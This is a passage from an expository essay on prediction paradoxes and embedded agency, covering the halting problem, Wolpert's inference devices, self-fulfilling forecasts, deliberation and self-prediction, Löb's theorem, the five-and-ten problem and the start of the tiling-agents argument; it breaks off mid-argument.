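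Syrakos wrote partly against philosophers who hoped that the paradox would leave room for free will in a deterministic universe. His example shows that it does not, because the paradox gives the block and dominoes no added freedom. Dzhafarov (2023), in a review of the article, objected that the paradox does concern the relation between determinism and predictability. A demon may be unable to predict whether it will move or stay in an hour, although it will do one or the other. The two positions are compatible. The paradox does not threaten determinism, but many readers of Laplace have wrongly inferred that if the past fixes an event, someone in the world could correctly announce it in advance. Syrakos himself holds that no physical system can predict itself perfectly.

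### The halting problem

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to a theorem about computers and concludes that an external demon may fail as well. The theorem goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 and concerns the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. A short proof shows that no program can solve this problem in every case.

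1. Suppose that a program H can solve it. Given the text of any program and any input, H always answers "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right.
2. Use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D asks H whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
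3. Run D on its own text. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever. If H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

This is a diagonal argument. If a table lists all programs down the side and their texts in the same order along the top, each diagonal entry is what a program does when given its own text. D does the opposite when given that text.

According to Takács, Gijsbers applies the argument to any demon that makes its predictions by following a definite procedure. If the universe can run the same procedure, someone can build a device inside the universe that runs it, finds out what the demon will predict and does the opposite. This works even if the demon reveals nothing and is outside the universe.

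Syrakos objects that the halting problem is about an unlimited future. We can always find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running it for that many steps, but we may be unable to find out whether it will ever stop. The lamp box doesn't raise that question, because it acts at a fixed time, noon.

The halting problem sets no deadline for the prediction, but one can be added to the proof. Suppose a demon has a method that predicts within a million steps what any program will print. Someone could write a program that applies this method to itself, which takes a million steps plus some for bookkeeping, and then prints the opposite of the prediction. The demon is wrong about this program. A slower demon that ran the program to the end would be right about it, and the program would not have time to run the slower method itself.

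So Gijsbers is right about an external demon whose method the device can finish running before it acts, but wrong about one that can use more steps than the device has before noon. Such a demon is possible because an external demon need not compute within the universe's time. An embedded demon has to give its answer by 11:59. Lewis and Richardson described the same race between predictor and avoider.

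For each predictor, Turing's proof constructs one program that the predictor gets wrong. Other deterministic systems, such as a lamp on a timer, can still be predicted. The proof therefore does not support the more sweeping conclusion that Takács draws from Gijsbers's work, that nobody could ever predict a deterministic system.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert found a version of the argument that involves neither programs nor wiring. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. Anything we might want to predict, such as the weather at noon, has a value in each history, so we can treat it as a function Γ on U.

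An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, including the question it is considering. Y(u) is its conclusion in that history, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each conclusion occurs in at least one history. The device *infers* Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that, in every history with setup x, the device concludes "yes" exactly when Γ has the value γ.

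Wolpert gives an example with only three histories.

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Γ can be 1 or 2, so the device needs a setup for each value. Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c and correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" In a the device concludes "yes" and Γ is 1, and in c it concludes "no" and Γ is 2. Setup 2 occurs only in history b and correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 2?", since the device concludes "no" and Γ is 1. The device therefore infers Γ.

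The definition is easy to satisfy. Under setup 2 the device can only conclude "no", and it still gets credit because "no" happens to be correct. Wolpert remarks that even being right by accident counts. This makes his impossibility results stronger, since a device that fails such a lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

His first demon theorem is that for every device there is something it does not infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device must be able to answer the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?", among others. That requires a setup in which it concludes "yes" exactly when it concludes "no". No such setup exists, because every setup occurs in some history, and in that history the device concludes only one of the two. In the table, the device gets this question wrong in all three histories.

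According to Wolpert's second demon theorem, two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob could each correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the other's conclusion. Then Bob has a setup in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's conclusion 'yes'?" and Alice has one in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's conclusion 'no'?" Because Alice and Bob are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. If Bob concludes "yes" in that history, then Alice also concludes "yes", because his answer is correct. But her answer is correct too, so Bob concludes "no", which is a contradiction. If Bob instead concludes "no", then Alice concludes "no", so Bob's conclusion is not "no", which is also a contradiction.

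Neither proof uses a law of nature. Different laws would change which histories are in U, but the same reasoning would apply to whatever histories remained. How a device reaches its conclusions also makes no difference. A computer more powerful than any Turing machine would still have some conclusion in each history, and we could ask it about that conclusion. Wolpert notes that the theorems hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and in one where signals travel faster than light. The definition does not involve time, so the theorems also apply to observation and memory, and a device may even give its answer after the event it is supposed to predict.

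Laplace could not get around the first theorem by adding more demons. If he built a second demon to infer whatever the first cannot, then a third, and an overseer to decide which demon should answer, the overseer and its demons would together form a single device with its own final conclusion, and the theorem would apply to that device.

### Does it matter if a device cannot predict its own answer?

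One objection is that the first theorem identifies only one rather contrived thing that a device cannot infer, namely whether it is about to print "no". Under the theorem, a device could still infer everything else we care about, including the weather, the orbits of the planets and the result of the next election, as long as these do not depend on its answers in a way that makes the answers wrong.

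The objection is right that the theorem excludes little by itself, but a device's answer is an event in the world and can have effects. If someone connects a lamp to the computer's output, with green for "yes" and red for "no", the lamp's colour carries the same information as the answer, so the computer cannot infer the colour either. The same goes for a drawbridge that opens whenever the lamp is green.

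The second theorem weakens the objection further because it limits what one device can know about another. If Alice can infer Bob's conclusions and the two are distinguishable, then Bob cannot infer hers, even though her conclusions are not obviously about him. Wolpert shows that, as long as their conclusions don't amount to the same variable, there are then at least three different yes-or-no questions whose answers Bob cannot infer. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest, so two rival forecasters cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other.

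Ismael observes that a prediction's effect on its own outcome is negligible when we forecast the tides in New Zealand, but can be very disruptive when we forecast what people will do. People read election forecasts before deciding whether to vote, and investors trade on one another's expectations, so the outcomes we want to predict often depend on the predictions themselves.

### When a published forecast can still be right

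A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts and still be correct. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can often achieve this by allowing for the public's reaction, and Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast p of a candidate's vote share, and some voters like to support the underdog. The higher the forecast, the lower the actual share, which is 0.8 − 0.4p.

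| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.560 | 0.576 |
| 0.571 | 0.571 |

Suppose that when a pollster publishes a forecast p, voters react to it and the result is 0.8 − 0.4p. A forecast of 0.500 then produces a result of 0.600, and a forecast of 0.600 produces 0.560, so both are wrong. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.4p, so 1.4p = 0.8 and p ≈ 0.571. This number is a fixed point of the voters' reaction, meaning that publishing it makes it come true.

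When the pollster forecasts a single share between 0 and 1, some forecast always matches the result it produces if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. If she publishes 0, the result cannot be lower than the forecast, and if she publishes 1, it cannot be higher. As she raises the forecast from 0 to 1, the result must therefore equal the forecast at some point. A more general theorem, due to L. E. J. Brouwer, covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

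The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the pollster must know how voters would react to forecasts she has not published. There may also be more than one correct forecast. For example, predicting that few customers will withdraw their money from a bank may keep everyone calm, while predicting that nearly all of them will do so may start a run. If both forecasts would come true, the forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between them, and her choice determines whether there is a run.

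It also matters that the result stays within limits. Syrakos describes an exam in which a student must hold a pencil one metre above the floor and predict what a timer will read when the pencil lands. She must indicate her prediction by holding the pencil for that number of seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so a prediction of p seconds produces a result of p + 0.45. The result varies continuously with the prediction but always exceeds it.

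The lamp box leaves no correct forecast for a different reason. Its only possible inputs are 0 and 1, and it turns each into the other, so there is no value in between that it could leave unchanged. Allowing probabilities as forecasts is not enough to fix this. A box could light red if the published probability of green is ½ or more, and green if it is less. The true probability of green would then be 0 if the forecast were at least ½ and 1 if it were lower, so no forecast would be correct.

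Chance can help if the box responds only to the button and not to the probability. If the demon tosses a fair coin to choose a button, each lamp lights half the time. A credence of ½ in green is then exactly right before the toss, although the demon still picks the wrong lamp every time. Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them, rely on this kind of randomization.

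## Can an agent know its own workings and foresee its own choices?

The lamp box defeats a predictor because it is wired to react to the prediction. An agent that tries to predict itself has the same problem without a box, because its own thinking is part of what it has to predict. It would presumably do better if it had a complete description of itself.

In *Embedded World-Models*, part of their survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant give a simple reason to doubt that an embedded agent could model the whole world in detail. It would have to model itself in detail too, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," they write. The self-model would also have to contain a model of the self-model, and so on without end.

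### A program that prints itself

This reasoning fails for one important kind of self-knowledge, which is knowledge of one's own program. An instruction in English shows why:

*Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself, including the quotation marks. The same trick works in the programming language Python:

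```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. In the template, `%r` marks a gap, `\n` a line break and `%%` a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the whole two-line program. The program avoids an endless series of copies because it stores only a template, which is shorter than its full text, and uses it both as the text with the gap and as the text that fills it.

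The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this is possible for programs of every kind. Take any computable procedure f with two inputs, the text of a program and some data y. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program p that does to its own text whatever f does to a text it receives:

p(y) = f(p, y)

If f counts the characters in a text, for example, then p prints its own length. The proof takes three steps.

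1. For any program x with two inputs, let S(x) be the program that runs x with x's own text as the first input. Given y, S(x) therefore outputs x(x, y). Writing S(x) requires only copying and pasting.
2. Let g be the program that outputs f(S(x), y) when it receives x and y.
3. Let p be S(g). Then p(y) = g(g, y) = f(S(g), y) = f(p, y).

Here g is the template, and S fills the gap. An agent that runs on a program can therefore know every character of that program, and this takes little memory.

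### Knowing one's whole state

A program's text usually stays the same while the program runs, but the contents of its memory change, including any part that describes the rest. The size of an agent's self-model limits how many of its memory states the model can describe correctly. Suppose an agent has 20 bits of memory and uses 10 of them for a model of its entire current state. The memory has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states, but the model has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Each setting describes at most one complete state, whatever code the agent uses, so the model can be correct in at most 1,024 states, about one in a thousand.

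The agent could try to stay in those states. Suppose each setting of the model means "the other ten bits are the same as these". The agent can make this true by copying one half of its memory to the other, but the copy adds no information, so the agent has only ten usable bits.

A bigger model doesn't solve the problem. With 19 bits, it could be correct in up to half of all states. With all 20, it could be correct in every state, but only trivially, because the model would be the agent's entire memory, with no room left for anything else. A summary is usually better. For example, four bits are enough to record how many of ten other bits are 1, whatever their values.

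The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved a similar result that does not depend on counting bits. *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or partly by chance.

In the classical case, a scientist in a sealed laboratory cannot distinguish two states of the laboratory that differ only in the position of a speck of dust behind her. Her brain and notes are in exactly the same condition in both states, and her conclusions are part of that condition, so they are the same too. She could turn around and look at the dust, but some other pair of states will still look identical to her unless the condition of her brain and notes determines the condition of everything else in the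 room. A colleague outside does not face this obstacle, because the colleague's notes are not part of the laboratory. In quantum physics, the theorem also implies that an observer cannot measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between herself and an outside system.

### Running a copy of oneself

An agent rarely needs to know its complete state to know what it will choose. If it has its own program and its next input, it could apparently run the program on that input and see the result.

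But the program would then include the instruction to run a copy of itself, so the copy would run another copy, and none of them would ever reach a decision. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same loop for two agents that each simulate the other. The agent can't avoid the problem by simulating more efficiently, as long as it traces every step. Like Scriven's predictor and avoider, it would need more steps than it has, because tracing a decision of 1,000 steps and reading the result takes at least 1,001.

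The agent could leave the simulation out of the copy, but then it would learn what it would have done without looking ahead, which may differ from what it will do now. A faster computer could run the program to the end, but if it reported the answer early, the agent would have a new input to react to, just as the lamp box does.

An agent can still often foresee its choices by using shortcuts. A program that always finishes by printing 7 can work out from its own text that it will print 7, without tracing the steps in between. The halting problem rules out a shortcut that works for every program, but many programs have one of their own. People also use shortcuts to predict themselves, as the chess player does when she infers from her draw offers in fifty earlier games that she will offer a draw again.

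### Can an omniscient agent decide anything?

The philosopher Derek Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that complete foresight would make rational choice impossible. He starts from three premises:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something cannot deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible action.
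3. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.

It follows that no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. Baker was criticizing theories in which a person's reasons depend on what such an agent would choose, but the argument doesn't rely on those theories.

The first premise is attractive because deliberating seems pointless when you already know the result, but it is too strong without two provisos that Baker adds. First, it should cover only knowledge from sources other than the decision itself, such as brain scans, oracles or past experience. Someone who has just decided to mow the lawn knows that she will mow it because she has decided to. Second, the premise should require certainty. A writer may know from experience that she won't finish a paper without a deadline and still sensibly think about finishing it, since she might have more resolve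 this time.

Baker argues that an omniscient agent meets both conditions. She can infer what she will do from the laws of nature and the state of her brain. Because she knows she is omniscient, she also knows that any evidence against her beliefs is misleading.

One might object, as David Hunt did to an earlier argument of the same kind, that this confuses "I will do it" with "I can't avoid doing it". Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist. Suppose she will order the soup, and will do so by deciding to.

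1. She is certain that she will order the soup.
2. She cannot give up this certainty at will. She has no grounds for doubt, and she did not form the belief by making a decision, so she cannot undo it by making another.
3. A perfectly rational agent cannot decide to do one thing while she is certain that she will do something else.
4. So, once she is omniscient, she cannot decide to order the salad.
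5. She could order the salad only by deciding to, so the soup is inevitable for her.

Perhaps an omniscient agent could set her knowledge aside while she deliberates, as a teacher ignores a student's taste in music when marking an essay. Baker answers that the teacher has a reason to ignore it, because it might bias the mark, but theories that define good reasons by what an omniscient agent would choose cannot supply such a reason before she chooses. She could instead make all her plans before becoming omniscient, but then her choices would not benefit from her omniscience.

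It is also hard to make her ignorant of her own actions and nothing else. Her actions follow from the laws of physics and the state of her brain, and also from her character and motives. She would have to be ignorant of many of these facts too, or fail to draw obvious conclusions from them.

Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes cases that count against Baker's first premise. Suppose a friend who knows you very well is sure that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend completely, so you are sure too. But you have not yet decided, and you don't yet see the reasons for adopting as clearly as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, your confidence in the forecast doesn't stop you from deciding, and if anything it grows. You used evidence to work out whether you *will* adopt, but you still have to decide whether *to* adopt, and for that you need reasons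 in favour of it.

Hieronymi's explanation is that an outcome can be certain and still be up to us. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, and nothing they do can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but they have nothing to decide. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but will happen only if you decide on it.

This considerably weakens Baker's argument. Even if the omniscient agent cannot decide on the salad, she gets the soup only because she decides on it. If she were going to choose the salad, she would have foreseen that instead. In Hieronymi's account, trouble arises when people predict they will do one thing but have most reason to do another. For example, a professor may have most reason to write a review but know he will never get around to it. A perfectly rational agent would not usually be in this position, since she would foresee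 herself doing what she had most reason to do.

There may be more reason to doubt the second premise. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek quotes Robert Stalnaker's remark that an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs doesn't need to deliberate, in the sense of working out what to do. Such an agent might still make decisions, but it would have nothing to work out first.

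### Putting odds on one's own choice

People are seldom certain what they will choose, but they often have some idea. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that they should not have even that while they are deciding, and summed up his view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On a weak reading, an agent who is deliberating cannot be certain which option she will choose. On a strong reading, she should not assign any credence to her choosing a given option, even an intermediate one such as 0.7. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong reading, and James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek reject it.

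Spohn's 1977 argument is about bets. Suppose a diner is choosing between white wine, which is worth $10 to her, and red, which is worth $6. Someone offers her a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. If she buys it and orders red, she gets $6 worth of wine and a $5 profit, for a total of $11. This is more than the white is worth, so she buys the ticket. If the ticket instead costs $4 and pays $6, the red wine and the $2 profit are worth only $8, so she turns it down and orders white.

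Both tickets offer the same odds, since each costs two thirds of what it pays. If the tickets were on rain and her credence in rain were 0.7, she would buy either one, for an expected profit of $0.50 or $0.20. With the wine, only the size of the profit matters, not the odds. So no betting rate measures her credence that she will order red, and Spohn concludes that she has no such credence.

Rabinowicz points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that this reasoning assumes she will order red once she has bought the ticket. If she had any doubt about that, she might not risk $10, so the argument that she has no credence in her own choice assumes that she is certain of it.

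Rabinowicz also considers a version without this assumption, and finds that offering her a bet changes how likely she is to order red. Hájek gives an everyday example of the same effect. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying. This is a reason not to measure his confidence with that bet, but it does not show that he has none.

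In principle, a different bet could do better. Rabinowicz imagines that the diner must agree to a price before she learns whether she will buy or sell the ticket. Suppose the ticket pays $10 if she orders red, and her credence that she will is 0.3. At a price of $3, both sides of the bet have an expected value of zero. At $4, buying would lose her $1 on average, so she refuses if she guards against the worse case. She accepts only the price that matches her credence. As long as she has no idea which side she will get, the deal gives her no motive to order either wine. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely this uncertain about what a deal will require of them.

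Levi's own argument supposes that she prefers white wine and is offered a ticket that pays $10 if she orders it. She can guarantee a win by ordering white, so she loses nothing even if she pays $10 for the ticket, and her betting rate is 10/10 = 1. If betting rates are credences, she is already certain that she will order white. But on the weak reading of the slogan, which Levi also accepts, an option is not available if she is certain she won't take it. Red is therefore unavailable, and the advice to choose the better wine no longer rules anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she has any credences in her options.

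Rabinowicz replies that her willingness to buy the ticket *and* order white does not show that she would buy the ticket on its own. At $10 the ticket can never make a profit, and it loses money if she orders red. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to swerve.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the diner controls both the ticket and the wine, so there is no room for such a doubt. If she considers the ticket on its own, she is predicting her choice and no longer deliberating about it. But then the betting rate of 1 reflects her control over the wine and is little evidence of how likely she thinks she is to order it. Levi concedes that credences in one's own options need not be incoherent, and calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

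An agent's credence that it will perform an act should not count in favour of the act. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply to Levi's side which agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. According to the reply, agents can avoid this reasoning without giving up such credences, because the expected utility of an act need not depend on how likely the agent is to perform it.

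Rabinowicz suggests that the credences can also help someone short of time, who can skip unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose. And it's difficult to forbid these credences without forbidding others. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he is not allowed a credence that he will go to Iraq, he is not allowed one that she will worry either. The diner may have expected all week to order white, because she usually does. On Levi's view, she should lose this expectation when she starts to deliberate, even though she has learned nothing that counts against it.

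Huw Price has argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about what she will choose. Hájek argues that she instead has more evidence than onlookers, since she has all of theirs and can also feel which way she is leaning. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, agrees that her position is special but argues that her beliefs about what she will do are so closely tied to the causes of her act that she can create new evidence, strong enough to outweigh any past pattern. On his view, she is therefore free to believe what she likes about her own act. Liu and Price consider the disagreement between Joyce and Levi largely terminological, because the belief that Joyce allows the agent to have about her act is one she controls, which is not what Levi meant by a prediction.

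The weak reading is easier to defend than the strong one. A diner with a credence of 0.01 that she will order red can still compare the two wines, but if she is certain she will order white, she gets the same 0/0 as the chess player. Certainty about one's own choice also causes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that proves things about itself takes $5 when it could have had $10.

### Death in Damascus

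Sometimes an agent's prediction of its own choice gives it a reason to choose differently. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man in Damascus meets Death, who says they have an appointment the next day. Death's appointment book already names the city, based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo overnight, and he will survive only if Death goes to the other city.

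Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. The man cannot change what is in the book, so he should use his present credences about where Death will be. But the book is reliable, so the more strongly he expects to go to Aleppo, the more strongly he should expect Death to be there. If we treat the predictions as perfect and assign survival a value of 1 and death a value of 0, the expected utilities are as follows.

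| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If he expects to go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, so he leans toward staying. He notices this, comes to expect Death in Damascus, and leans toward Aleppo again. Rabinowicz cites this instability as a reason to think people do have credences in their own options, because the instability would be hard to explain without them.

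Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a process of this kind, in which the agent repeatedly raises its credence in whichever options look better than its current mixture of inclinations. If the man changed his mind completely each time, he would go back and forth forever. If his adjustments are small enough, his credence settles at ½, where neither city looks better. This is a fixed point, like the pollster's correct forecast. Suppose the ride to Aleppo also lowers the value of going there by 0.1. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 1 − p − 0.1 and Damascus is worth p, so the fixed point moves to p = 0.45, where the two are equal.

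Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that an agent should maximize expected utility in light of all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. The man's inclinations are part of this evidence, because they indicate where Death will be. When his credence is 0.9 and Damascus looks better, he has just learned something about what he is likely to do, so he should not act on that comparison yet. At the equilibrium he has nothing more to learn from his inclinations, and he may choose either city. He will regret either choice, but Joyce holds that it can be rational to make a choice you know you will regret.

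This settles what the man should believe before he chooses, but it does not help him pick a city. Once he decides on Aleppo, his credence that he will go there rises toward 1, and Damascus looks better again. Joyce must therefore hold that only the comparison at the equilibrium counts. The expected utility of 0.5 is also strange, since the man is nearly certain to die wherever he goes. He gets this figure by treating Death's location as fixed when he compares the two cities.

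Levi's view would avoid the instability, but it has a serious drawback. If the man is not permitted a credence about where he will go, he is not permitted one about where Death will be either, even though he knows how reliable the book is. Levi accepts a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem, another case with a reliable predictor, and says it is not a proper decision problem.

An omniscient agent in Damascus could not settle on a credence of ½, because it would already be certain which city it was going to. If it were certain of Aleppo, it would know that Death would be there and so, according to causal decision theory, would have most reason to stay, while if it were certain of Damascus, it would have most reason to leave. The reply to Baker was that a perfectly rational agent foresees itself doing what it has most reason to do, but no such forecast is possible here.

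## What goes wrong when an agent proves things about itself?

An agent that knows its own program can prove theorems about what the program will do. If the premises are true and the proofs are valid, the theorems are true. Problems arise when the agent also reasons about its own proofs, which it must do to know whether it can rely on them.

### The paradox of the Knower

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the paradox of the Knower in 1960. It grew out of an old puzzle about a judge who tells a prisoner that his hanging will come as a surprise, but the simplest version needs no hanging. Let S be the sentence

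*Ada does not know S.*

Three principles about her knowledge together lead to a contradiction:

1. If Ada knows a sentence, it is true.
2. Ada knows this about herself. In particular, she knows the sentence "If Ada knows S, then S".
3. Ada knows everything that follows, by logic and arithmetic, from what she knows.

Suppose Ada knows S. Then by principle 1, S is true, so she does not know it, which is a contradiction. So Ada does not know S. Since that is what S states, S is true. This argument derives S from one assumption, "If Ada knows S, then S". By principle 2 she knows that assumption, so by principle 3 she also knows S, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that she does not.

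The self-reference can be expressed in arithmetic as well as in English. Logicians code sentences as numbers, so that arithmetic can describe them. The diagonal lemma then works much like Kleene's template. For any property the language can express, the lemma provides a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property.

Principle 1 is hard to give up, because nobody can know a falsehood. Principle 3 is a strong idealization, as the chess player shows, but Charles Cross argued in 2001 that the paradox survives without it. Anthony Anderson proposed a hierarchy of kinds of knowledge, similar to Tarski's levels of truth. The standard models of epistemic logic avoid the paradox because knowledge in them applies to sets of worlds, and nothing guarantees that some set corresponds to S. An agent that searches for proofs works with sentences, so it cannot avoid the paradox this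 way. But if we replace "Ada knows" with "the system can prove", we can see which principle fails.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955, Martin Löb proved a theorem about every consistent formal system strong enough for elementary arithmetic. If such a system proves □P → P, where □P means "P is provable in this system", then it also proves P. So the system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can also prove P.

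The proof uses three facts. If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check the proof. It proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B. It also proves □A → □□A. Now suppose the system proves □P → P.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L states "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. Since the system proves L → (□L → P), it also proves □L → □(□L → P), and from this □L → (□□L → □P).
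3. It proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
4. With the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It therefore proves □L too.
6. From □L and □L → P, it proves P.

A system that proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would have proved its own consistency, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, a system that proved □P → P for every P would prove every sentence, so a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

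Principle 2 of the Knower therefore fails for provability, because a sound system cannot prove its own soundness. Principles 1 and 3 still hold, since everything a sound system proves is true and it can draw the consequences that principle 3 requires. The sentence "the system cannot prove this sentence" is then true but unprovable.

A stronger system may well prove that a system T is sound. For example, one can add the soundness of T to T as a new axiom, but the enlarged system still cannot prove its own soundness.

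### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it cares about is money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program for it. The agent knows its own program, and it also knows that its payoff is whatever it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

"If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This seems foolproof, since $5 is not more than $10. Yet if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

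Let P be the sentence "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing."

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search then finds this proof, or another proof of the right form, and the agent takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true too, because in logic an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.
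3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The search has a time limit, but a version of Löb's theorem applies to limited searches too. The agent has made no logical mistake and believes nothing false. "If I take $10, I get nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and "if I take $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. To choose well, the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the $10, and it can't learn this from a logical "if" once its choice is settled. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof makes the agent take the $5, which keeps the proof's conclusion true.

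Treating the two bills the same way doesn't reliably solve the problem. An agent could look for any proof that assigns a payoff to each bill, then take the bill with the higher payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on the world being simple. If a complicated program computes the same payoffs, the proof of those face values gets longer, while the misleading proof stays about as short as before and may be found first.

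### Making the agent less sure of its choice

The agent could allow for some uncertainty, since even perfect knowledge of a program leaves room for hardware faults. This avoids the chess player's division by zero, but the agent may still imagine the alternatives badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and an agent with damaged circuits would probably do many other harmful things. It therefore expects going right to end badly and goes left, whatever is actually down the right path. An agent that is only 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can also find the misleading proof for the case in which it does.

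Another repair makes the agent take an action whenever it becomes too sure that it won't. In the proof-based version, the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take the $10, and if it finds one, it takes the $10. Step 1 of the argument above then fails, because even if P is provable, the agent might first have found a proof that it would not take the $10, and then taken it. Only a system that proves falsehoods contains such a proof, but the agent's system cannot rule out the proof without checking every candidate, because ruling it out in general would amount to proving its own consistency.

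For an agent that learns from experience, the corresponding rule is epsilon-exploration, which makes it try each action with some small probability. If the agent faces many similar choices, it will eventually take the $10 and learn the result. An agent that already knows which bill is better, but still picks the $5 at random in 1 per cent of rounds, loses an average of five cents per round. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat the rounds in which it doesn't explore as a separate case and ignore what exploration had taught it.

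A more serious problem is that taking an action at random may have different consequences from taking it reliably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. An applicant who learned from such thefts that stealing is profitable, and then planned to steal routinely, would not get the job.

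People have no trouble with this problem. Someone who is sure to take the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", which is odd but harmless. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to take the $5 either. They use the example to show that decision theory lacks an account of something people do easily. The problem also looks trivial from outside, where one can swap in a different agent and compare the payoffs, but an embedded agent can observe only one program, its own.

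Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each program finds a proof and cooperates, so the sentence is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the sentence is provable, so both programs cooperate. The programs can have different code, as long as each can reason about the other's.

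### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when an agent has to rely on proofs it has not yet seen. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn, as identical tiles cover a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove in a system T that the action is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

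The agent cannot check each of the successor's future actions, since a faster successor is useful precisely because it will think of things the agent has not. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves to be safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

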